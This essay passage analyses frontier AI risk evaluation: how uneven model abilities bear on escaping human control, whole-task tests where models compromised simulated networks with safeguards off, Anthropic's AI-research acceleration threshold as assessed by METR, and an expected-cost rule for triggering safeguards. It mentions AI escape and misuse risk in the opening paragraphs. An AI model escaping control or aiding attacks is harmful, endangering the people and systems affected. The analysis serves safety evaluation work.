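Morris and colleagues think a very uneven model arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities. It may lack the breadth to carry out a complicated plan by itself, so it would depend on people to get past its weak points. But they also think that strong abilities in coding or science, combined with little common sense, could increase the risk of misuse and of accidents, for instance if the model pursues a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences.

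Both claims can be true of the same model. Suppose, for example, that a harmful project has three steps that must all succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another.

| | Expert step | Routine step | Simple practical step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1% | 90% | 95% | 0.9% |
| Model alone | 60% | 90% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Each step done by whichever is better at it | 60% | 90% | 95% | 51% |

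Neither the person nor the model is likely to succeed alone, but together they have an even chance. If the next model gets the simple step right 95% of the time, its chance of succeeding alone rises from 2.7% to 51%, while the person and the model together do no better than before. If it instead improves at the expert step, from 60% to 90%, the person and the model together succeed 77% of the time, but the model alone still succeeds only 4% of the time.

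The 51% figure holds only if the person knows when to trust the model. People are often bad at this, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with consultants showed. A person who followed the model at every step would succeed only 2.7% of the time. Uneven performance may therefore hinder some careless criminals, but patient ones can learn where a model is weak, on their own or from others.

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the peaks and the general floor of a model's ability. They point out that safety frameworks currently look for peaks in particular areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks. They see a rising floor as an early warning too, because a generally more capable model is more likely to develop new peaks and better able to combine its abilities in a complex plan.

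They offer this as an argument and call for research to test it. The calculation above supports tracking both, since improving the simple step and improving the expert step had quite different effects. The floor has to be the weakest of the abilities that a given harm requires, because including unrelated ones, such as bookshelves, would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The jaggedness index is also unsuitable here, because it falls when a model overcomes its weaknesses, which may be when the model becomes able to act alone.

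### Testing the whole task

Evaluators can give a model the whole task in a safe simulation instead of inferring the result from separate test items. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does this with simulated company networks. In December 2026 it reported that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done.

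Astra is the model that misjudged the library shelf. If it lacks other simple skills, it either didn't need them for this attack or worked around them. An evaluator who had concluded from its failures on easy tasks that it was too unreliable for such a long task would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and respond. It is still far more direct evidence than a score on questions about computer security, and the institute thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

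An evaluator learns less from a failure on a whole task. The earlier model's failures were good evidence that it couldn't complete the attack under those conditions, but a model that gets stuck at the second of thirty steps may be able to do the remaining twenty-eight. To test whether a person could make up for the weakness, the evaluator can supply the missing step and let the run continue. If the model then finishes, its failure was no protection against an attacker who can do that step.

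Some tasks, such as making a biological weapon, are too dangerous to run in full even as a test. Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. This measures what people can do with the model, which is what matters for misuse. But the evaluator still has to argue that the harmless task is similar enough to the dangerous one for the results to carry over.

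### A threshold met by expectation

For AI research, a developer can observe the outcome directly, because the research happens in-house. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that the company "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, that automated research plausibly account for much of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

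Doubling the rate of progress is a large change because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings 3 times as much computing power and 3 times the efficiency, a 9-fold increase overall. A year at double the rate must match two ordinary years, an 81-fold increase ($9\times9$).

To replace the whole research staff, models would have to be good at every part of the job, so a single serious weakness would prevent it. Uneven models can double progress much sooner, if they do the programming and analysis while people do whatever the models are bad at. Morris and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting that models especially good at software engineering could speed up AI research even if they remained poor at coming up with new ideas, provided that engineering was what had been limiting researchers.

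*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from November 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the model doesn't seem close to replacing the research staff, and that Anthropic doesn't think it has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. A securities filing dated 10 November states that the company has met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

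It makes sense to base a threshold like this on an expected doubling of progress, because test results can show a doubling only after the faster research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A policy that required an observed doubling could therefore take effect too late.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't reveal which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw far more than the public did, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

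Even people who had the evidence found it hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures for that period, just short of the threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has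 crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and says this is her own opinion.

### When to act under uncertainty

Few of these judgements will be certain, so a developer needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose that a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary safeguards, does 1 unit of harm, and that a missed danger does 20.

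If the developer adds the safeguards, the expected cost is $(1-p)\times1$, since they are wasted only when there is no danger. If it doesn't, the expected cost is $p\times20$. Adding them is better when

$$20p>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\tfrac{1}{21}\approx4.8\%.$$

At a probability of 10%, for example, the expected loss is 2 from waiting and 0.9 from acting, so the developer should act. At 2%, the losses are 0.4 and 0.98, so the developer should wait. These figures assume that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half of the damage, the developer should act only if the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%.

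Under this rule, an evaluator should ask how much less likely a dangerous model is to fail in a given way than a harmless one. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. To justify waiting, the evidence has to lower the odds to 1 to 20. A failure does that only if a dangerous model is less than 0.45 times as likely to fail in that way as a harmless one. Failing the library shelf question is much too weak as evidence, because a model that can break into networks may fail it as often as one that can't.

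A carefully run test of the whole task can be enough. Suppose a harmless model always fails it, and a dangerous model fails 30% of the time because the evaluators didn't bring out its full ability. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%, and the developer can wait until the next test.

For Anthropic's AI research threshold, METR's best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the chance that it had at least doubled was around one half. METR's comparison period isn't exactly the one in the policy, and the policy has further conditions, but these would have to cut the probability about tenfold to bring it below the rule's 5% cutoff. If a missed danger really is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the dispute over whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 2 shouldn't have delayed any safeguards.

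Many people will object that the rule triggers safeguards too readily. If a developer acts when the probability is just over 5%, about 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. A company with several thresholds and several models would nearly always have an active alarm, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. Filters against misuse also block some biologists and security engineers who have good reasons to ask. Pausing development could backfire too. Anthropic now declines to promise strict safeguards that would apply whatever its competitors do, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

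A defender of the rule can reply that it should produce frequent false alarms, because a miss does so much more harm. People accept smoke alarms that go off for burnt toast. Anyone who thinks false alarms do more harm than the rule assumes can change the ratio. If a missed danger is only 5 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 17%, and if it is 100 times as harmful, above 1%.

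The ratio can also differ between safeguards. Keeping records of how people use a model is cheap and easy to stop, so it makes sense at a low probability, whereas a pause needs a much higher one. Anthropic suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. Companies have already acted before they were sure. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections against weapons misuse on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

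The reply is convincing for monitoring, filters and better security, which a developer can relax if the alarm turns out to be false. It is less convincing for a pause, because the downside of a pause depends on what competitors do. People who agree about a model's abilities can still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of that downside.
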